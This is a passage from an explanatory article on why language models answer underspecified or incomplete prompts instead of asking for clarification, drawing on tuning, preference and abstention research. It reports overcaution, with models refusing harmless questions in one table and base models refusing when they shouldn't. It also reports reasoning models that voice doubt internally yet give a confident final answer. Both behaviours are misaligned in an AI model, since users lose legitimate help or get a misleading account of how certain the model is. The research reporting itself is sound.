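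This is good evidence of model error, at least in translation. Yoshida and colleagues concede that one of their own tests also points to model error. They trained GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, to write the last sentence of five-sentence stories. The most probable ending was empty for 28.7% of the stories, although the training stories were clean. They suspect that the model had retained some of what it learned in earlier training about where documents end.

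*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) accepts that a model makes an error if it gives empty outputs any probability when they have been filtered out of its training data. It prefers to call this incorrect generalisation, because the data came from a source that did include empty outputs. The paper points out that few people would risk even $1,000 to win $1 on a bet that a test set contained no empty outputs. A model that gives them a small probability similarly allows for the chance that some will appear.

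Both explanations can be right because they concern different data. The filtered translation data shows that noise isn't necessary, and the calculation with the abstracts shows that model error isn't necessary either. "Noise" is also a slightly misleading word for a base model such as LLaMA-7B. A web page that ends right after a question is a real document, so a model that gives the end token a small probability there is reflecting the web accurately.

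### What later work found

Later experiments support the idea that having many good outputs matters. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammatical error correction, using the same type of model for both. A sentence usually has many good translations but only a few good corrections. Widening the beam search, which brought it closer to the model's most probable output, lowered the quality of translations but not of corrections. The most probable correction had about 40% of the probability on average.

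How a model assigns probabilities also matters. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) tested translation models that replace softmax with a function that can give a token a probability of exactly zero. These models gave the empty translation a higher probability than the beam search result much less often than softmax models did. In *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, Eikema (2024) still doubts that any existing explanation is complete. He argues that a model must spread its probability to handle contexts it has never seen, so its most probable output can be good but shouldn't be expected to be.

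LLaMA-7B is small and old by the standards of 2026, and exact searches of this kind on newer models are hard to find. In the closest recent work, *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested the broader question of whether more probable outputs are more often correct. They often are across different questions in the same dataset. But switching to a method of choosing tokens that produces more probable outputs doesn't reliably improve accuracy, and among several responses to the same prompt, probability is a poor guide to which one is right.

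A base model can still produce good answers when its search is steered towards them. Yoshida and colleagues ran a beam search on 14,000 instructions with LLaMA-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and had a separate program score the results. They counted 82.4% as failures because the output was empty or scored too low. They then trained a small classifier to predict, from a partial output, whether the finished one would pass, and used it to steer the search. This works roughly as "A:" did for the Annie question, by favouring continuations that answer. On 248 other instructions, human raters preferred the steered output 55.0% of the time and the ordinary one 30.5% of the time, and the rest were ties. Yoshida and colleagues treat the result as suggestive, partly because they had to use a compressed copy of the model.

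## How does instruction tuning turn continuing into answering?

Instruction tuning trains a base model further on pairs of instructions and good responses, such as "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" and a recipe. The model still predicts the next token, and training still lowers the same kind of loss. But the training text is now conversations in a fixed format, and only the assistant's part counts towards the loss.

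### One training example

Take the instruction "Can you remind me to call Sam at six?" and the response "Sure, I'll remind you at six." Training on this pair has four steps:

1. Software puts the pair into the chat template: a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response and the end token.
2. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it.
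3. Software adds up the loss for the response and the end token, ignoring the instruction.
4. Training adjusts the model to make this response a little more probable after this instruction.

Writing *x* for everything up to and including the assistant marker, and r₁ to rₙ for the tokens of the response:

loss = −[log P(r₁ | *x*) + log P(r₂ | *x*, r₁) + … + log P(end token | *x*, r₁, …, rₙ)]

The formula has no preference for answering. If the response in the pair were "Which Sam?", the same training would make "Which" more probable.

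Every response closes with the end token, so the model now gets regular practice at stopping after a complete reply, but none at stopping before the first word unless the data includes empty responses. Training also does little to rule out an empty turn. It lowers each wrong token's score in proportion to the probability that token already had, so the score of an end token with a probability of 0.0001 hardly changes.

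Ignoring the instruction tokens in the loss is a convention and may not be the best choice. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports on 525 models trained with different weights on the instruction and the response. Neither counting only the response nor counting both equally gave the best results.

### What the assistant marker changes

In the earlier invented example, the most likely continuation of "Who played Annie?" was another quiz question. After tuning, the assistant marker identifies the text as a conversation in which an assistant replies to a user, because it appears only in such conversations. The model's task changes from continuing a document to giving the assistant's reply. Assistants in the training data don't reply to one quiz question with another, so "Who played Oliver?" becomes very unlikely.

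The assistant's replies depend on the training pairs. Suppose 100 of them contain questions like the one about Annie, and 95 of the responses name one person, four cover several versions and one is a question about which version the user means. Training moves the model's probabilities towards these frequencies. Sampling would then produce a clarifying question about once in 100 replies, and greedy choice would never produce one. If half the responses had been clarifying questions, sampling would produce one about half the time.

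When a user sends "Can you remind me to call", the template closes the user's turn after "call", so the rest of the sentence is no longer the likely continuation. The training pairs probably include very few broken-off messages, since people who write instructions for a dataset usually finish them. The closest examples are complete requests for reminders with responses that confirm them, and "Sure, I'll remind you to call!" follows that pattern.

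### Training on responses alone

Instruction tuning may teach a model which response belongs to which instruction, or only what responses look like in general. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) separated these possibilities by training two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on responses alone, a method they call response tuning. They used LIMA, a public set of 1,030 carefully chosen instruction-response pairs, and replaced every instruction with an empty string.

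The models were then tested on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model picks the better of two responses, with a correction for the advantage of length. The opponent was the same base model trained on full instruction-response pairs, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. The response-tuned Llama and OLMo models won 43.3% and 43.7% of the time, compared with 2.4% and 4.7% for the untrained base models.

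The response-tuned models must have learned the connection between instructions and responses in their original training. Hewitt and colleagues checked this by testing whether a model gives an instruction's matching response a higher probability than a good response to some other instruction. Base Llama did so 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the version trained on instruction-response pairs (77.4%). For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. A base model can pass this test and still not answer, because text that isn't a response at all may be more probable than either response.

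Hewitt and colleagues also considered simpler explanations. The word "assistant" in the template might already tell a base model to be helpful, but neutral markers labelled A and B gave almost the same win rate for Llama, 41.8%. Some LIMA responses begin by restating the instruction, which could reveal the missing instruction to the model. The researchers used GPT-4 to find and rewrite 99 of these, and OLMo's win rate hardly changed (43.3%). The base models might also have been trained on instruction data already, since developers increasingly include it in the first stage of training. The researchers could not rule this out for Llama, but OLMo's developers had not intentionally included any.

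### Training on poems and chess games

If response tuning works by teaching the model what good responses look like, training on unsuitable responses should fail. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with five narrow datasets. One contained only requests for poems with given titles, each answered with the poem. The other four contained school mathematics problems, short Python programs, recipes and chess games.

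| Training data | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Every dataset except chess produced a model that followed many kinds of instructions. When asked how the US states got their names, the recipe-trained model opened with a hyphen, as all its recipes did, and then listed states with explanations. The mathematics-trained model used the style of its training data on similar problems. On most other instructions, the only obvious trace of that training was that its answers ended with four hash signs and a whole number, the format for final answers in its training set.

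The chess-trained model replied to the question about the states with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because chess games begin in so few ways. A model that has learned to start almost every reply with the same few moves is unlikely to start with an explanation instead.

These win rates are well below those for response tuning, so the choice of responses matters. But a model can still learn to answer general questions from data that contains no such answers. In all five datasets, each input is paired with a finished product, such as a poem or a program, and never with a question about what the user wants.

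### Three hand-written rules

Hewitt and colleagues then left out training altogether. They wrote a small set of rules that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, turned the scores into probabilities with softmax, and multiplied these by the base model's probabilities:

p(*w* | *x*) = p_base(*w* | *x*) × p_rules(*w* | *x*) / Z(*x*)

Here *w* is a candidate token, *x* is the text so far, and Z(*x*) rescales the products so they add to 1. A score of *s* multiplies a token's probability by eˢ relative to a token with a score of zero.

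1. **End the reply eventually.** The end token's score is 15/250 times the number of tokens in the response so far. After 50 tokens, the rule makes the end token about 20 times more likely relative to unscored tokens, and after 100 tokens about 400 times. At the very start the score is zero, so the rule doesn't encourage an empty turn.
2. **Change the probability of 15 tokens.** Two forms of the left angle bracket and the vertical bar, which appear in the template's markers, get −4. Two forms of "I" get −5, "We" gets −3 and "should" gets −6. "What" also gets a penalty (−3 in the paper's table, −5 in its code). Seven tokens get +1: the exclamation mark and six used in formatting, such as the hash sign and the line break.
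3. **Avoid repetition.** Every token already used in the response gets −1.5, which cuts its relative probability to about a fifth.

With all three rules, base Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned version, slightly more than it won after training on mathematics problems. It won 10.4% without the end-token rule, 14.3% without the repetition rule, and 16.3% without the 15 token changes. Of its three answers printed in the paper, the researchers consider only an explanation of kickball really satisfactory, though they say they didn't pick the best ones.

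The second rule suggests that the rules do more than release an ability to answer. Hewitt and colleagues penalised "I", "We" and "should" because base models used these words to refuse when they shouldn't have. The penalty on "What" must also make some clarifying questions less likely, such as "What time?" in reply to the reminder. So declining was already among the base model's likely replies, and the rules favour answering partly by making refusals and clarifying questions less likely.

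The three rules also don't show that tuning makes only small changes. Hewitt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a base model would have chosen 77.7% of the tokens in a good response. They compare this to a weak chess program that makes the same move as a strong one 95% of the time. Working out which moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

### Adding refusals to the responses

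An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently tested response tuning in the same year. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, they used four newer base models and the responses from three public datasets. Three students judged replies to 805 instructions and rated 1% to 6% of the base models' replies acceptable, compared with 81% to 97% after response tuning and 86% to 99% after tuning on instruction-response pairs.

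Training on pairs still helped models follow the details of instructions. One instruction was to write exam questions, each followed by two keywords in brackets, separated by a semicolon. The model trained on pairs did this correctly, but the response-tuned model put the keywords before each question and used commas. On a benchmark that breaks instructions into separate requirements, response-tuned Llama-3.1-8B met 69% of the requirements, while the version trained on pairs met 77%.

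The responses don't have to come from an instruction dataset. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 passages from news articles, which GPT-4o had first rewritten in the friendly tone of an assistant. The model gave appropriate replies in a similarly concise style. In another test, An and colleagues skipped training and put a few example responses, without instructions, into a base model's prompt. The model handled new instructions about as well as it did when the examples were complete instruction-response pairs.

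In their most useful experiment for understanding the other outcomes, they added up to 500 refusals of unsafe requests to 1,000 ordinary responses, again leaving out the requests. A model trained this way learns how a refusal reads but has no examples of when to give one. The table shows the results for the LIMA responses with 500 refusals added. The last column gives refusals of harmless questions worded to look unsafe.

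| Base model | Training | Unsafe requests refused, no refusals in data | Unsafe requests refused, 500 refusals in data | Harmless questions refused, 500 refusals in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Responses only | 24% | 72% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Pairs | 41% | 80% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Responses only | 38% | 85% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 26% | 77% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | Responses only | 24% | 41% | 4% |
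| Mistral-7B | Pairs | 25% | 69% | 9% |

An and colleagues conclude that response-tuned models come close to those trained on instruction-response pairs. Gemma and Llama did here, but Mistral lagged far behind. Llama's refusal rate was high, and it also refused more harmless questions. Still, all three models refused unsafe requests much more often than harmless ones, so they must have used something they learned before response tuning.

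This suggests that a base model can already match many kinds of reply, including answers, to the messages they suit, and that the responses in the tuning data determine which kinds become likely. If so, a model tuned on data that includes clarifying questions without their prompts should also ask such questions in roughly the right places, but neither study tested this. Both studies used complete instructions, so they also don't show what a response-tuned model would do with half a sentence.

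### How much is already in the base model?

Hewitt's and An's results imply that the ability to answer is largely present in the base model and takes little training to bring out. Their models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, but the effect seems to grow with model size. In An and colleagues' study, students accepted 90% of replies from the response-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma models and 84% from the 2-billion-parameter ones.

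*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports this with qualifications. It notes that base models don't reliably follow an instruction on its own, but a base model given one worked example could describe a target distribution fairly well. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap), it came within 0.10 of the target on three of five tasks and within 0.20 on all five. The tuned model came within 0.10 on all five.

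The same experiments suggest that instruction tuning concentrates probability on one answer. As the researchers added more of the weight change from tuning to the base model, its most likely answer became more probable and its samples moved further from the target. For a question like the one about Annie, a similar effect would make the model name the same actress more consistently, even if it could name both.

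A model can also contain information without being able to use it. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) compares seven base models with their tuned versions and finds an internal pattern of activity associated with analogies in every base model. Artificially strengthening this pattern in the Gemma-2 base models changed the output a lot but produced noise instead of analogies. These models don't follow instructions, so it is hard to tell whether the problem was specific to analogies. The Qwen-2.5 base models in the same study already follow instructions, so the term "base model" now covers both kinds.

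Tuning changes more than the style of the output. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) presents evidence that it alters how models process repeated information. The paper also cites earlier findings that tuning adjusts attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, so that they pick up relationships relevant to the instruction. These findings are compatible with the idea that the ability was latent before tuning, because a small amount of training can change a model internally in ways that make existing abilities easier to use.

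### Training on preferences

After instruction tuning, developers usually train the model further on people's preferences, as OpenAI did in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People compare responses to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores each response. The chat model then produces new responses, and further training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

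The usual formula for the reward model, called Bradley-Terry, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reminder gets two replies, "Sure, I'll remind you to call!" and "Call who, and when?", and 73 of 100 raters choose the first. A reward model matches this split if it scores the first reply 1.0 higher than the second. But a chat model trained only to maximise this score would confirm the reminder every time, even for the 27 raters who wanted the question. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the instruction-tuned model, which makes the shift less extreme.

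Raters often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two public datasets in which several raters judged each comparison. They found clear disagreement on 39% of the comparisons in one dataset and 24% in the other. In the samples they analysed by hand, underspecified prompts contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements. One prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database). One response described itself as a server, while the other agreed to pretend, showed a command prompt and asked "Now what?"

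When raters disagree about which of two responses is better, developers commonly keep only the majority's choice. Reward models trained this way predicted about as strong a preference when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed. Training on every rater's choice didn't fix this. The gap between the scores for two responses was slightly worse than chance at identifying the comparisons on which raters had disagreed.

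### Do raters prefer an answer to a question?

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists raters' preference for long answers among the usual faults of preference data, along with a taste for fluent wrong answers, but doesn't measure either. Zhang and colleagues note earlier findings that raters favour longer responses on average, but individual raters differ. Length was a factor in 38% of the disagreements Zhang's team analysed in one dataset and 44% in the other. In one example, raters disagreed over two models' answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53.

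Clarifying questions are usually short, but a preference for length doesn't prove a preference for answers over questions. More direct evidence comes from language models acting as judges, which developers use to evaluate chat models and sometimes to produce preference data. For a set of underspecified prompts, Zhang and colleagues had a judge score each response out of 10. Responses that covered several readings averaged 8.48, and those that asked for clarification 6.94. In a separate benchmark, they found six underspecified prompts for which one of the competing models had asked a question, and that model lost on five.

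Six cases are very few, and the 8.48 score is for covering several readings rather than guessing one. Covering every reading works for the Annie question but not for the reminder, so a judge that scores clarifying questions lower in both situations would be right only about the Annie question.

In a 2023 study, Shaikh and colleagues searched for questions in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preferences provided by a model. They found a question in 13.77% of the preferred responses and 18.35% of the rejected ones. The difference is clear, but the search counted every kind of question, and the rejected responses may have been worse in other ways.

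They then trained the model Mistral-7B, first on example conversations and then on the UltraFeedback preferences, and had it play the supporter in emotional support conversations. The first stage had no measurable effect on how well the model matched human supporters in where it used questions and acknowledgements. During the second stage, the match got worse for clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements.

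The finished model asked for clarification slightly more often than before the preference stage, in 0.93% of messages instead of 0.47%, but both figures are too uncertain to show a real increase. The timing of its requests got worse. In other models, trained on preferences from real people, the three acts together became less frequent, by an average of 7.0% with one training method and 12.1% with another.

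Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate about why raters' comparisons might discourage clarifying questions. Raters normally see the conversation so far and choose between possible next replies. At that point, a guess can look complete, while a clarifying question has yet to produce anything useful. The researchers got better results from labels based on what happened after the user replied. This shows that the later turn contains useful information, but not that its absence caused the habit of guessing in commercial models.

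The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) confirms that developers normally collect a preference only on the last prompt of a conversation. Some of the problems caused by a wrong guess appear later. Shaikh and colleagues looked at WildChat users who had used the service more than once and found that 10.7% of their sessions began with the user correcting or rewording an instruction from a session in the previous 30 minutes. A rater comparing replies in the earlier session would not have seen these corrections.

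### What outsiders can check

Anyone can download LIMA, UltraChat or UltraFeedback and use a program to count the empty responses in minutes. Shaikh and colleagues searched UltraChat, the dataset of example conversations they used for the first stage, for questions but not for empty responses. They found that the assistant asks at least one question in only 11.83% of the conversations.

No one outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can run that search on the data behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. These models probably saw almost no empty turns in training, because people hired to write responses write something, and a blank record looks like a mistake to delete. The companies' raters may also undervalue clarifying questions, as the public evidence suggests. But a company could have told its raters to reward good questions, or added empty responses on purpose, and outsiders could learn of it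 only from the company or from how the finished model behaves.

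## How often do current models answer incomplete prompts, and do they notice what is missing?

Researchers test finished models by sending them defective questions and recording how they respond. The models usually answer. In the tests below, models under their default instructions asked for missing information in 0% to 18% of their replies. It is harder to establish whether they notice the gap, because a model that notices may still answer.

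### What models decline to answer

The broadest test is *AbstentionBench*, which researchers at Meta assembled from 20 datasets. It mixes ordinary questions with more than 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some of these have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. The rest are underspecified, either because it's unclear what the user wants or because a necessary fact is missing from the background, as when someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight.

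The researchers made underspecified maths questions from word problems by deleting everything before the final question. A problem about a boy who buys 36 pencils and gives away 5 would become "How many pencils does he have left?" They measured recall, the share of such questions on which a model abstained. A small language model judged the replies and was right 88% of the time on a hand-labelled sample, so small differences between models mean little.

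Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did no better. The 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 had almost the same average recall. Models that got more ordinary questions right weren't reliably better either. The more accurate models declined to answer more often on the shortened maths problems, but less often on questions about events after their training.

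*AbstentionBench* also compares the stages of training, using Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage. Instruction tuning and preference training made the model decline more often on most kinds of question. But on questions with missing background, like the one about the dog's weight, recall fell sharply during instruction tuning and ended below that of the base model. The researchers suspect that the tuning data contains few prompts of this kind. That fits the evidence from response tuning, where the replies in the data largely determined which kinds of reply became likely.

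### Training to reason

The last stage of Tülu's training lowered recall. That stage rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as the number at the end of a maths problem. To test for the same effect in stronger models, the researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the instruction-tuned models they came from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less often on average, even in maths and science.

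Longer reasoning didn't fix this. When s1.1 could reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its recall on the unanswerable ones stayed flat or fell. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Sometimes a model expressed doubt about a question in its reasoning but still gave a definite answer in its final reply.

The researchers suggest that the reward used in training is the cause. If every training problem has a correct answer worth 1 point, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model trained only this way is never trained on a problem where declining to answer scores better than guessing. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, though, and it covers only two pairs of models from the period of GPT-4o and o1.

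A system prompt describing when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often when they should, with little increase in needless abstention. So models answer incomplete prompts by default partly because they haven't been told when to abstain.

### Vague questions to research agents

A wrong guess wastes more time when the answer takes longer to produce. Deep research agents use a language model to run many web searches and write a long report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested how three of these agents respond to vague questions.

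They first looked at what people leave out. Three junior researchers used one of the agents for two weeks and reworded their questions until they got a satisfactory answer. Of the 203 questions they reworded, 176 ended up with information that the original lacked. The original had left out the scope (such as the period or population) in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

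Wen and colleagues then had a model remove the same kinds of information from the questions in three benchmarks, and checked the edited questions by hand. They ran each agent on the complete and incomplete versions of each question, and scored both reports against what the complete question asked for.

Removing everything at once cut GPT-5.4's average score on one benchmark, ResearchQA, from 0.61 to 0.22. The other two agents' scores fell by a similar proportion. The citations didn't get significantly worse, which makes the problem easy to miss. For example, one complete question was about using nebulised tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the tonsillectomy wasn't mentioned, one agent wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, so its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

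The table shows what the agents did with the most heavily stripped questions. Each range covers the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

GPT-5.4, the only general-purpose model of the three, asked for clarification far more often than the two trained specially for research, but mainly when the question was very vague. When only the scope was missing, it asked in at most 1.7% of cases, although its reports got significantly worse on two of the three benchmarks. Asking would have been of little use for DR Tulu, since it supports only single-turn conversations and a user couldn't have replied.

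"No sign of noticing" means that a model found no mention of the gap in an agent's reasoning or final report. The model's judgments closely matched the researchers' on a sample of 192 responses. An agent could still have contained some trace of the problem that did not appear in what it wrote.

### Requests for advice in real chats

Benchmarks use questions that researchers wrote or edited. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, instead studied 16,447 opening messages from three public chat collections, all from real users asking an assistant for advice. They used a model to record features of each message, such as the number of firm requirements and named alternatives, and grouped the messages into six styles by statistical clustering. They then used the model to read the assistants' replies separately.

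| Style of request | Assistant gave a direct answer | Assistant asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 67% | 6.7% |
| Open-ended | 55% | 7.4% |
| Detailed requirements | 59% | 6.8% |
| Comparison of named options | 58% | 7.4% |
| Long, with little usable information | 19% | 8.1% |
| Short, vague and personal | 44% | 11.9% |

These rates are higher than the 2% of turns that Shaikh and colleagues found across a broader set of chats, perhaps because advice depends more on the user's circumstances. But they are still low for the vague styles. When users sent a short, vague message, assistants asked about one in eight of them for more detail.

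The long, uninformative messages were about as vague as the short ones, but assistants asked for clarification hardly more often than after a typical message, and the difference was not statistically significant once Baek and colleagues controlled for topic, length, assistant and source. Assistants also rarely gave these users a direct answer. The two percentages imply that at least 73% of these users got neither an answer nor a question. Instead, assistants discussed the subject without settling anything and made fewer than one recommendation on average, compared with about four for a typical message.

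Baek and colleagues think the form of the message makes the difference. "Any laptop you'd suggest? Not sure what I need" is obviously vague, whereas three paragraphs about starting college, a broken old computer and a noisy roommate can hide the fact that the user never mentioned a budget. The pattern held within every topic and message-length band. But this doesn't prove that the wording caused the replies, since people who write long, unfocused messages may also want different things. Two human readers confirmed that direct answers were much rarer for this style, but the 19% figure is uncertain because readers disagreed about what counts as a direct answer.

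### Answering before the user has finished

People also spread a request over several messages. In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues found that models do much worse when instructions arrive piece by piece than all at once. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built on this finding in *Knowing When Not to Answer* by writing 423 conversations in which the user reveals one requirement per message. A user might first ask for a program that adds up a list of numbers, then say to skip the negative ones, and then explain what to do with an empty list. For every message, a fixed rule determines whether the model has enough information yet.

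Four small open models from 2025 and 2026 (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Ministral-3-8B and Granite-4.1-8B) answered too early in 92% to 99% of the conversations.

### Recognising ambiguity on request

Su and Cardie tested whether ten models could tell that a question is ambiguous. They gave each model the same 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search queries in which people have marked the ambiguous ones (575 of this sample). In one condition the models received only the question, and in the other the researchers asked them whether it was ambiguous.

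When given only the question, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Claude models asked for clarification most often, in up to about 5% of replies to ambiguous questions. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly labelled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones.

That gap is real, but the second figure overstates how well the models recognise ambiguity. They did noticeably worse on the unambiguous questions, which they often called ambiguous too. A model that called every question ambiguous would get 100% of the ambiguous ones right without being able to tell the two kinds apart. GPT-4 tended to make the opposite mistake, judging roughly 90% of the unambiguous questions correctly but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. An assistant that acted on such judgments would either ask many needless clarifying questions or miss most of the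 necessary ones.

Models and people also noticed different things. When Su and Cardie compared their explanations, models pointed too often to names that several people share and too rarely to missing scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" The junior researchers in Wen and colleagues' study also left out scope more often than anything else.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them more accurate and even less likely to ask for clarification. The passages seemed to signal that the question had an answer. This matters for assistants that search the web before replying, since a search nearly always finds something.

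The ten models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old. GPT-5.4's results in the research test suggest that newer models ask more often in some conditions. But Wen and colleagues didn't separately ask the agents whether the questions were vague, so we don't know how large the gap is in that model.

### Finding the flaw and answering anyway

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, which shows some of this happening. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models maths problems with something essential removed or garbled. They prompted the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

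Even with this invitation, the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the problems. They did better on an easier set of word problems, abstaining on 31% to 82%. The larger models generally abstained more often, whereas size made little difference in *AbstentionBench*, although these five models span a much smaller range of sizes.

The model failed in two ways. Sometimes it made up the missing information. In a problem comparing an appliance's price in a shop with its price in a television advertisement, it added a $9.99 handling charge. Other times it kept reasoning until it hit the limit of 10,000 tokens. One problem used the symbol ⊗ for an operation without defining it. The model wrote several times that it lacked information, but each time it began the next thought with "Wait", and it never reached a conclusion. If an application hides the working notes, the user might see nothing. This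 wouldn't count as an empty turn, because the model didn't end the turn itself.

Liu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning at intervals and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model correctly answered "I don't know" at one of these points. When they asked why the problem was unanswerable, it often gave the right reason.

The models' spontaneous remarks about the undefined symbol are better evidence that they notice what is missing than their explanations are. Asking why a problem is unanswerable reveals that it is, so a model might find the flaw only because someone told it to look.

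### Reading the signal inside a model

Researchers can also test, without asking the model, whether it recognizes that a question is unanswerable. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, in this case whether the question is answerable. Liu and colleagues trained probes on the numbers their five models computed while reasoning. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and for most of the models their accuracy passed 80% by the end.

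They also used the probe to intervene on maths problems with missing information, monitoring the model's reasoning and pushing it towards abstaining when the signal was strong enough. This raised abstention on the harder problems to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on answerable problems changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

Kamiński and colleagues tested how well probes for such a signal work on data they weren't trained on. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen unanswerable question a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe trained on one set of maths problems scored 0.77 to 0.97 on a different set. Probes that detect when a passage lacks the answer scored 0.77 to 0.90 on new passages.

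Models may represent incomplete prompts differently from questions that nobody can answer. Probes trained on unanswerable questions, such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it, scored near chance on one of the maths sets. But the result changed when the researchers controlled for wording or read a different layer, so they leave open whether the two representations are separate.

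Probes trained on single questions also failed in conversation. In the middle and later layers of three of the four models, they scored between 0.20 and 0.55 at detecting whether the user had said enough. New probes trained on conversations scored about 0.93, but a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages scored 0.91. When the researchers compared only messages at the same position in a conversation, both scored about 0.8. The probes show that the information is present inside the models, as it is in the text, but not that the models use it.

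### What happens when a detector decides when to ask

Kamiński and colleagues then used the probe during the conversation. Whenever the probe estimated a more than 50% chance that information was missing, the software prompted the model to ask a clarifying question instead of answering. A simulated user replied with one of the requirements it had not yet revealed. The table shows how often each model ended the conversation with a correct result.

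| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite-4.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 60% | 51% | 81% |
| Instruction to ask when unsure | 76% | 81% | 46% | 77% |
| Recap of all user messages before the final answer | 84% | 83% | 63% | 86% |
| Probe decides when to ask | 69% | 68% | 58% | 85% |
| Perfect detector decides when to ask | 72% | 68% | 66% | 86% |
| Questions at random moments | 51% | 54% | 30% | 58% |
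| Questions until the user has nothing to add | 82% | 72% | 75% | 92% |

The probe helped Granite and Gemma, hurt Qwen and made no clear difference to Ministral. It detected missing information better than chance: between 74% and 88% of its questions came when something was missing, compared with 54% to 58% of questions asked at random moments. But even a perfect detector would have added at most 8 points. Most of the remaining failures came after the user had replied, when the model didn't use the new information well. For Qwen and Granite, a simple recap of everything the user had written worked better than any method of timing the questions.

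On single questions, models behaved correctly (abstaining when necessary and answering correctly otherwise) 15 to 21 percentage points more often with the probe than with no help. A one-line instruction to abstain when unsure beat the probe by 5 to 9 points. This counts against the idea that models need a better detector, since much of the benefit on these questions came from telling the model that it could decline.

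These are small models, and the simulated user never misunderstands a question or gets tired of answering. Real people do both, so asking would look worse with them.

### Speech recognisers that transcribe silence

The gap between a signal and an action is easiest to see in speech recognition, where the right response to silence is to write nothing. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, turns audio into text one token at a time and has an end token, as chat models do. In *The Null Token Knows*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) gave the small version of Whisper 300 clips of silence, noise and music, and it wrote words for 91.7% of them.

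The end token's score at the first position distinguishes these clips from speech, with an AUROC of 0.999 in the largest version and 0.835 in the small one. But even if the end token scores higher on silence than on speech, a word can still outscore it. Suppose the end token scores 6 on silence and 2 on speech, while the best word scores 8 on silence and 12 on speech. Greedy decoding picks the word both times. Whisper's standard settings forbid the end token at the first position, but lifting that ban made no difference because a word usually scored higher anyway.

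Adding a fixed amount to the end token's score can stop the model from producing text for silence, but it also deletes some speech because real scores for silence and speech overlap. In the invented example, where they don't, adding 3 would make the model output nothing for silence (9 against 8) and still transcribe speech (5 against 12). Borodin and colleagues measured both errors, producing text for silence and deleting speech, for the small version of Whisper on new clips.

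| Version | Invented words per minute without speech | Lost words per minute of speech |
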